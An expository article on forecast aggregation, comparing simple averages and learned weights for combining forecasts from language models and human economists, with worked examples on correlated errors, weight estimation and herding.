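Combining the three models helps more than Spiro's description of them as "a single oracle with noise" suggests. Their Brier scores were 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183, which, together with their biases and correlations, imply that a simple average would score about 0.150. That is 15% better than a typical model and also better than the best one. By the same arithmetic, averaging an unlimited number of equally varied models would remove about 22% of a typical model's error, while asking Turtel and colleagues' model repeatedly would remove at most about 5%. The two studies used different models and questions,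 but the gap suggests that averaging across models can remove much more error than averaging repeated answers from one model.

The average of Spiro's three models would still overestimate the probability of "yes" by 0.11, but that bias accounts for only 0.012 of its score of 0.150. Most of the rest is error that varies from question to question, including the part nobody could have predicted.

The models may have learned some of their biases from people. On technology questions that resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, 0.25. Across five subject areas, the models' biases and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87. Five is a very small sample, and the similarity disappeared in a smaller set of later questions. If the similarity is real, averaging the forecasts of people and models would cancel less error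 than their obvious differences suggest.

Combining human and machine forecasts can still help. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, which made the models' forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate. Simply averaging the human and machine forecasts gave even more accurate results.

### Three votes to buy

The highest correlation between models' errors comes from stock market advice. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. On 177 occasions, each model said either "buy" or "sell" and the stock's movement over roughly the next month was known. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the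 same as a typical model. The majority of three independent voters, each as accurate as a typical model, would have been right 64.9% of the time.

When all three models gave advice, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Claude recommended selling in 1.8% of its calls, Gemini in 8.5% and DeepSeek in 27.5%.

These figures are based on votes, which can hide a lot of disagreement. One model might give a stock a 51% chance of rising and another 90%, but both would count as votes to buy. Zhang also left out advice to hold, so uncertainty didn't count as disagreement. When all three models vote to buy, they are necessarily right or wrong together.

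A string of "buy" votes doesn't prove that the underlying forecasts are too optimistic either. Stocks in the sample rose in about 53% of periods in calm markets and 62% of periods that followed a fall, so someone who knew nothing else would be right to vote "buy" every time. A majority vote of these models added nothing in Zhang's study, but an average of their probabilities might have done better.

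### Beating the best model

A user who can see several models' records will want to know whether a combination can beat the best of them. That depends on how much worse the other models are and how similar their errors are. For two models with no bias, let r be the standard deviation of the weaker model's errors divided by that of the better model's, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Their simple average beats the better model if

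r² + 2ρr < 3.

The table shows how large the weaker model's squared error can be before averaging stops helping.

| Correlation of errors | Largest squared error of the weaker model, relative to the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 times |
| 0.5 | 1.70 times |
| 0.77 | 1.27 times |
| 0.96 | 1.04 times |

At the correlation Spiro found, a weaker model is useful if its squared error is less than 27% above the better model's. At a correlation of 0.96, the two models have to be almost equally accurate for the weaker one to be useful. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for models that answer questions: the best team would consist of the most accurate models if their errors were independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model from a different family may be the better choice.

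Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of language models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Each team used five forecasts per question, chosen from five available models, with at most three from any one model. All the models received the same research, so their disagreements didn't come from finding different articles. The best of the 101 possible teams used two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

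Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team overall. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which favours whichever team was lucky. They give no confidence intervals and treat the sizes of the differences as only indicative.

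A team can also become more diverse if its members receive different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which models that each received a different part of the evidence herded less and revised their forecasts more substantially than models that all saw the same material. In other research the survey covers, discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

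### Why the studies disagree

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by excluding the best forecaster from the combination. They took 70 forecasters, each a particular model with its own instructions and information, from the public test ForecastBench. They arranged these in 16 overlapping groups and formed 1,121 pairs from the weaker members. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster when the pair was weighted using other questions. With a simple average, this happened in 8 groups.

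These results overstate how well pairs would do in practice, because Peng and colleagues picked out the successful ones, from about 70 per group, only after seeing the test results. A pair chosen at random matched or beat the strongest forecaster 28.1% of the time with learned weights and 6.2% of the time with a simple average. Larger teams hardly helped. Teams of three succeeded in 12 groups, and teams of four or five succeeded in 11.

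The split between training and test questions also made the task easier. Some questions came in related versions, such as whether it would rain in two cities or in only one of them. Peng and colleagues assigned these versions to training or test at random, so the weights could come from questions closely related to the test questions.

A venture tournament gave the opposite result. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 20 models to compare every pair of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, and used each model's answers to rank the projects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. Combining the top three models lowered the correlation to about 0.69, and combining all 20 also did worse than Gemini alone. Adding the best human investor to Gemini lowered it to 0.67.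 Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Several differences between these studies help explain the results. Csaszar and colleagues weighted models equally, although some of the 20 were much weaker than the best. Every model also saw the same standardised project summary, so combining them could not pool private evidence. And they scored rankings, which lack the guarantee that applies to an average's Brier score. The top three models had correlations of about 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, and their combination did worse than any of them.

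Hindsight favored combinations in the study by Peng and colleagues, which gave them many chances to win, but favored the single model in the study by Csaszar and colleagues, which compared combinations with the model that proved most accurate. Nobody could have identified that model beforehand. The sample of 30 projects was too small to separate the leading models statistically, and the models' accuracy rankings had a correlation of only about 0.54 with their rankings in a second sample of 26 projects, although Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed among the strongest. Someone who had to choose a model in advance might therefore have gained more from combining several than the comparison with the eventual winner suggests.

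### Learned weights and known outcomes

Douven found the largest advantage for learned weights. He asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and didn't let them search the internet. His main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. A logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, had a Brier score of 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The simple average scored 0.313 and the median 0.343.

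The simple average was therefore worse than always forecasting 0.5, which scores 0.25, and the logistic regression was only slightly better. Much of its advantage probably came from moving overconfident forecasts toward 0.5. Douven also found a formula that scored 0.243 using only the difference between two models' forecasts. Its probabilities always fall between 0.27 and 0.73, so it avoids large errors whatever the two models forecast.

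Greater caution can't explain all of the improvement, because moving every average toward one half would have left their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. The simple average had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance at separating events that happened from events that didn't, while the logistic regression reached 0.633 and the neural network 0.657. The learned weights must have recovered some information that equal weights had cancelled out, unless the improvement was luck, which is possible with only 94 questions.

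Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. If two models share a bias toward "yes" but only one has useful evidence, subtracting the uninformed model's forecast from the informed model's removes the bias and keeps the evidence. A simple average can't do this because it gives every model the same positive weight.

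Some of the disagreement between studies may come from contamination, where a model has already seen a question's outcome in its training data. Douven's models were right 5 to 26 percentage points more often on questions that had resolved before their training data ended. On his original set of 208 questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than the average of the large commercial ones. The gap was only 8.9% on the 94 uncontaminated questions, probably because much of the large models' apparent skill came from remembering outcomes.

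Contamination can distort an aggregator's weights as well as a reader's judgement. A remembered outcome looks like excellent information, so weights learned from old questions may favour the models that remember most, even if they are no better at forecasting new events. Douven's aggregators learned from contaminated questions and still beat the average on uncontaminated ones, which makes their success more impressive.

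Contamination is hard to remove afterwards. Spiro excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct. Claude's Brier score then rose from 0.161 to 0.212. The human crowd's score also rose, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though those people had forecast before the outcomes were known, so some of the excluded questions must have been easy. The correlation between the models' errors barely changed, at 0.78, so memory of the outcomes does not seem to have caused the correlation.

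Schoenegger and colleagues avoided contamination by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occurred, and so did Csaszar and colleagues. Their results still differ, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Schoenegger and colleagues compared a crowd of models with a crowd of people, while Csaszar and colleagues compared a crowd of models with its best member.

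## When a simple average is the better choice

Learned weights easily beat the simple average in Douven's study of language models, but economists have mostly found the opposite. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out which weights minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. Equal weights often do better than these in practice, although in theory they never can. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, note that the problem was already visible in Bates and Granger's own article.

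In a 2004 study of economic growth in seven countries, James Stock and Mark Watson used the name "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages outperform more sophisticated combinations. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), their combined forecasts did well against single models, but the best weights often depended little or not at all on past data. The puzzle also appears outside surveys of economists. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* examines a standard method that predicts how much a stock index will fluctuate by combining its fluctuations over the previous day, week and month. A simple average of the three was much more accurate than a combination with weights fitted to past data.

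### The cost of estimating weights

Suppose two unbiased forecasters have error variances of 1 and 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × √1.5, or 0.612. If the better forecaster gets a weight of w and the other gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)² + 2 × 0.612 × w(1 − w).

The squared error is lowest, at 0.882, when w is 0.696. Equal weights give 0.931, so the best weights, about 0.70 and 0.30, lower the squared error by 5%.

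That gain is available only to someone who knows the best weights. The same variance can also be written as

0.882 + 1.275(w − 0.696)²,

where 1.275 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights are 0.196 away from the best ones, which costs 0.049. If an estimated weight typically misses by 0.196 too, it costs just as much, and the effort of estimating it has gained nothing.

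By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, even in the best case. For the two forecasters here, the increase is 0.882/T, which cancels the whole gain from weighting when T is 18. With ten forecasters and the same potential gain, it would take 162 past outcomes, or about 40 years of a quarterly survey, for the gain to offset the increase.

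Unpredictable events make the best weights harder to estimate. If an unforeseeable shock adds 1 to both variances and to the covariance, the best weights and their 0.049 advantage over the simple average stay the same. But the error added by estimating the weights rises to 1.882/T, so the estimated weights need 38 past outcomes instead of 18 to match the simple average.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this estimation error, using simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They also supported the popular shortcut of ignoring the correlation between forecasters' errors and weighting each person by the inverse of their squared error. In the example, the shortcut's target weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which are slightly worse than the best weights but easier to estimate. The table shows the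 approximate squared error of each method.

| Past outcomes | Equal weights | Estimated best weights | Estimated weights that ignore correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.905 |
| 40 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.931 | 0.891 | 0.896 |

(The approximation slightly flatters the estimated weights when there are few outcomes.)

In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) ran a simulation a million times, each time estimating the weights on two forecasts from 30 observations. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the best weights made the error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did, while the shortcut raised it by about 1% at most. When the forecasts differed most in accuracy, estimating the best weights lowered the error variance by 16% and the shortcut lowered it by 14%. The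 shortcut therefore achieved nearly the same improvement with much less risk of doing worse than equal weights.

Claeskens and colleagues also point out that weights and forecasts often come from the same data. The two can then be correlated, which makes the combined forecast biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased. But this bias was negligible in their simulation, and the larger variance caused most of the loss of accuracy.

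### Why there is so little to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if even the best weights would improve little on a simple average. They bring no improvement when all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, a case that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) discusses. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal accuracy a plausible default when nobody can be sure who is better.

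Elliott and Liao checked how close real economists come to this case, using US growth forecasts from 1968 to 2019. They formed all 6,648 groups of three economists who had forecast the same quarter more than 40 times. On new data, equal weights beat the estimated best weights in about half of the groups, so the two methods did about equally well. But estimating weights is easier in such small groups, because there are only two numbers to estimate.

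The economists' errors had similar variances and were positively correlated. Elliott and Liao generated random sets of forecasters with these features and found that knowing the best weights would usually improve on equal weights by less than 5%. For seven forecasters, the error added by estimating the weights exceeded nearly all the possible gains with 100 past outcomes, and about 90% of them with 200.

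These sets left out cases where the best combination gives some forecasters a negative weight. When Elliott and Liao included such cases, the result reversed. With five forecasters and 100 past outcomes, the squared error was 1.46 for estimated weights and 1.53 for the simple average. Without those cases, it was 1.53 for estimated weights and 1.49 for the simple average. This may help explain Douven's result, since nine of his 15 language models had negative weights.

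A simple average can also do badly when several forecasters are near copies of one another. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, two forecasters made independent errors and three others made almost identical forecasts. Averaging all five gave 60% of the weight to what was in effect one opinion, and the squared error was 1.66. The best possible combination, a simple average of the two independent forecasters, had a squared error of 1.50. Searching past results for the best group to average gave 1.52, so an organiser who suspects duplication may do better to drop some forecasters than to fit a weight for each.

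Another explanation for the puzzle is that researchers fail to notice when elaborate weights are better. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) show that the usual tests often can't detect a real difference in accuracy between two combinations, and that researchers then favour the simpler one. This is a good reason not to read "no significant improvement" as "no improvement", but weak tests don't explain the cases where equal weights clearly had the smaller error.

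### Euro-area forecasts and Walmart sales

*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters to compare the simple average with other methods, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance, estimated best weights, and a Bayesian method that pulls estimated weights back toward a safer starting point. It tested each method on outcomes that had not been used to set that method's weights. Only a few methods beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

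Anyone who tries many methods will find some that win by luck. Genre and colleagues therefore applied White's reality check, a test of whether the best of several methods beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. They concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would last. In an earlier version, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) had judged the improvement for inflation significant even after allowing for this problem, so the evidence for inflation is fragile.

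In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) were more optimistic about weights. Using growth and inflation forecasts from the same survey, they found that estimated weights performed well, even with many forecasters, when every weight had to be positive and the weights had to add up to one. This restriction prevents weights such as 3 for one forecaster and −2 for another, which may fit past data closely but magnify any new difference between the two.

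Su, Guo and Zhang's *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for unequal weights. Their method starts with weights based on past accuracy, then reduces the weight of any forecaster whose current forecast is far from the rest. They tested it on forecasts of Walmart's daily sales from a 2020 competition, learning the weights from the first three weeks and testing them on the fourth.

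| Method | Change in error from the simple average, 5 teams | Change in error from the simple average, 10 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' method | −2.3% | −4.7% |
| Weights based only on past error variance | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| The team with the best past record | +9.7% | +12.0% |
| Weights from a regression | +24% | +58% |

These are root mean squared errors. In squared error, the improvements are about twice as large, at roughly 4.5% and 9%, which is comparable to the 5% in the worked example. Su and colleagues also report improvements for US economic forecasts, where participants join and leave over time.

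The setting suited learned weights, since the test week immediately followed the training weeks and the same teams forecast 154 related sales series. Even so, the regression did far worse than averaging. Su and colleagues chose the teams by their final competition ranking, which nobody would know in advance, but all the methods used the same teams. The results support modest departures from equal weights, but they also show the risk of estimating weights freely from 21 days of data.

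*The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes getting around short records by training a neural network on simulated data where the true weights are known. How well this works must depend on how closely the simulations resemble the real series.

### Choosing an aggregator

The right aggregator depends partly on why forecasters disagree. If they have all read the same material, most of their disagreement is probably noise, and a probit average or a median is a good choice. If they know different things, extremizing, pivoting or a prediction market can use knowledge that an average dilutes. Satopää and colleagues warn that treating private knowledge as noise could make the combined forecast much less accurate.

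Someone who can't tell which case applies can compromise. Suppose the average forecast is 0.70 and extremizing would raise it to 0.84. If 0.70 is right, extremizing adds 0.02 to the expected Brier score. If 0.84 is right, leaving the average alone adds the same amount. A forecast of 0.77, halfway between the two, adds only 0.005 in either case.

The way to correct a shared bias is to shift all the forecasts, and the direction of the shift matters more than its exact size. A shift in the right direction lowers the squared error as long as it is less than twice the bias, so even a rough correction is likely to help. In the euro-area survey, the ECB found that forecasters had overestimated economic growth on average, which is a reason to shift their forecasts down. But temporary errors made up more of the total than persistent ones, so the improvement would be limited. If nobody knows the direction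 of the bias, no formula can correct it. It may then be better to ask a different question, as Simmons and his co-authors did when they asked football fans for the margin of victory.

When past outcomes are available, it is safest to estimate as few numbers as possible. Recalibration needs two, however large the crowd is. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating two numbers from 40 outcomes adds about 5% to the error, so recalibration is worthwhile if it corrects more error than that. Separate weights for 50 forecasters would require 49 numbers, which 40 outcomes can't determine without further assumptions. For a one-off question with no comparable history, it is sensible to use an average unless the organiser has a believable base rate or a second answer from each person.

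Past outcomes are also less useful if forecasters' relative accuracy changes. In the worked example, suppose the two forecasters' error variances swap, so the one with 70% of the weight now has the larger variance. The combined variance rises from 0.88 to 1.08, while equal weights still give 0.93. The unequal weights therefore give a lower expected variance only if the chance of such a swap is below 25%, and estimation error would lower that threshold. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites research in which lasting changes in the economy make equal weights more accurate than weights that were once the best.

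If the changes are gradual, one can update the weights after every outcome. *From Many Models, One* (2025) uses methods of this kind. They have a mathematical upper bound on the combined forecast's total loss and don't assume that the forecasters are unbiased.

Finally, a better aggregator has to improve the forecast enough to justify the extra work. Lowering the squared error by 5% makes the typical miss less than 3% smaller. This could matter a lot to a retailer that orders thousands of products every day, but hardly at all to a committee making one decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the aggregator matters only if it moves the forecast across the point where the decision changes. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 5%. Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.84 then lead to the same decision, but forecasts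 of 0.03 and 0.07 lead to different ones. If overconfidence would do much more harm than caution, that is also a reason to avoid extremizing, because a simple average is never more confident than the most confident forecast in it.

### Preparing forecasters for an average

An organiser can also keep the simple average and change what the forecasters know. Averages work best when people have the same evidence and make independent errors, so the organiser can share the evidence first and then ask for private forecasts.

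In the coin game, the average of two forecasters who had seen different tosses had a Brier score of 0.094, although their combined observations determined the outcome. If each tells the other what they saw, both forecasts are right every time, and so is their average. Nobody then has to estimate how much their evidence overlaps or choose an extremizing factor.

Forecasters can also share base rates. If six of 40 comparable treaties were signed by their deadlines, everyone can start from 15% and adjust for what is special about the current case. This should reduce noise, because people no longer choose their own starting points. It might also reduce a shared tendency to overestimate change, which averaging can't do. The reduction in bias would probably be small, though, because the Good Judgment Project's training covered base rates and still reduced mostly noise.

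Forecasters given the same briefing may share its mistakes. In an example from *Decision System Engineering*, averaging the judgments of twelve similarly trained judges cuts the noise to 29% of one judge's but leaves almost all of the bias. A briefing should therefore include the evidence against the organiser's view, and preferably give facts rather than conclusions.

### The risk of herding

Sharing forecasts is riskier than sharing evidence, because people may copy one another's errors. Suppose 100 people answer a question in turn, and each person after the first sees the average of the earlier answers and gives the midpoint between it and their own estimate. The first person's estimate gets 11% of the weight in the final average instead of 1%. If the original estimates had independent errors of equal size, the final average is only as accurate as a simple average of about 42 of them.

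The result is different if all 100 people answer privately before anyone sees the average. If everyone then moves halfway toward it, the average doesn't change, but the estimates are half as spread out. The crowd therefore looks more certain without being more accurate.

Jan Lorenz and his co-authors found a similar pattern in a 2011 experiment, which Simoiu and colleagues summarise. People answered factual questions and could change their answers after learning what others had said. Their answers moved closer together, but the crowd's error did not shrink, and the truth ended up nearer the edge of their range. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of answers falls while the squared error of their average stays the same, the individual answers must have become more accurate on average. Seeing other people's answers can therefore help individuals without helping the crowd, and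 can mislead anyone who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Simoiu and colleagues tested three kinds of social information in an experiment with 1,000 questions. They randomly assigned participants to see the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, three of the most confident answers, or, in the control group, nothing. Seeing the crowd's answer made the crowd less accurate. The other two kinds of information made little difference, perhaps because people can see how much others disagree from three separate answers but not from a single consensus figure.

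Other experiments they review show that influence can also help. In one, 34 groups of 40 people made estimates while communicating through different networks. The average became more accurate after people communicated when everyone had equal influence, but when a few people had central positions, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate those few were. In another, by Asher Koriat, discussion made groups more accurate on questions individuals tended to get right and less accurate on those they tended to get wrong.

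All of this concerns estimates and factual questions more than forecasts. Satopää and colleagues expected discussion in the forecasting tournaments to have mixed effects, because team members can share useful evidence but also conform to one another. The teams did well, but their members had time to do research and a reason to be accurate, so an ordinary meeting may not do as well. An organiser can test whether discussion helps by collecting private forecasts before and after it and comparing the two averages once the outcomes are known.
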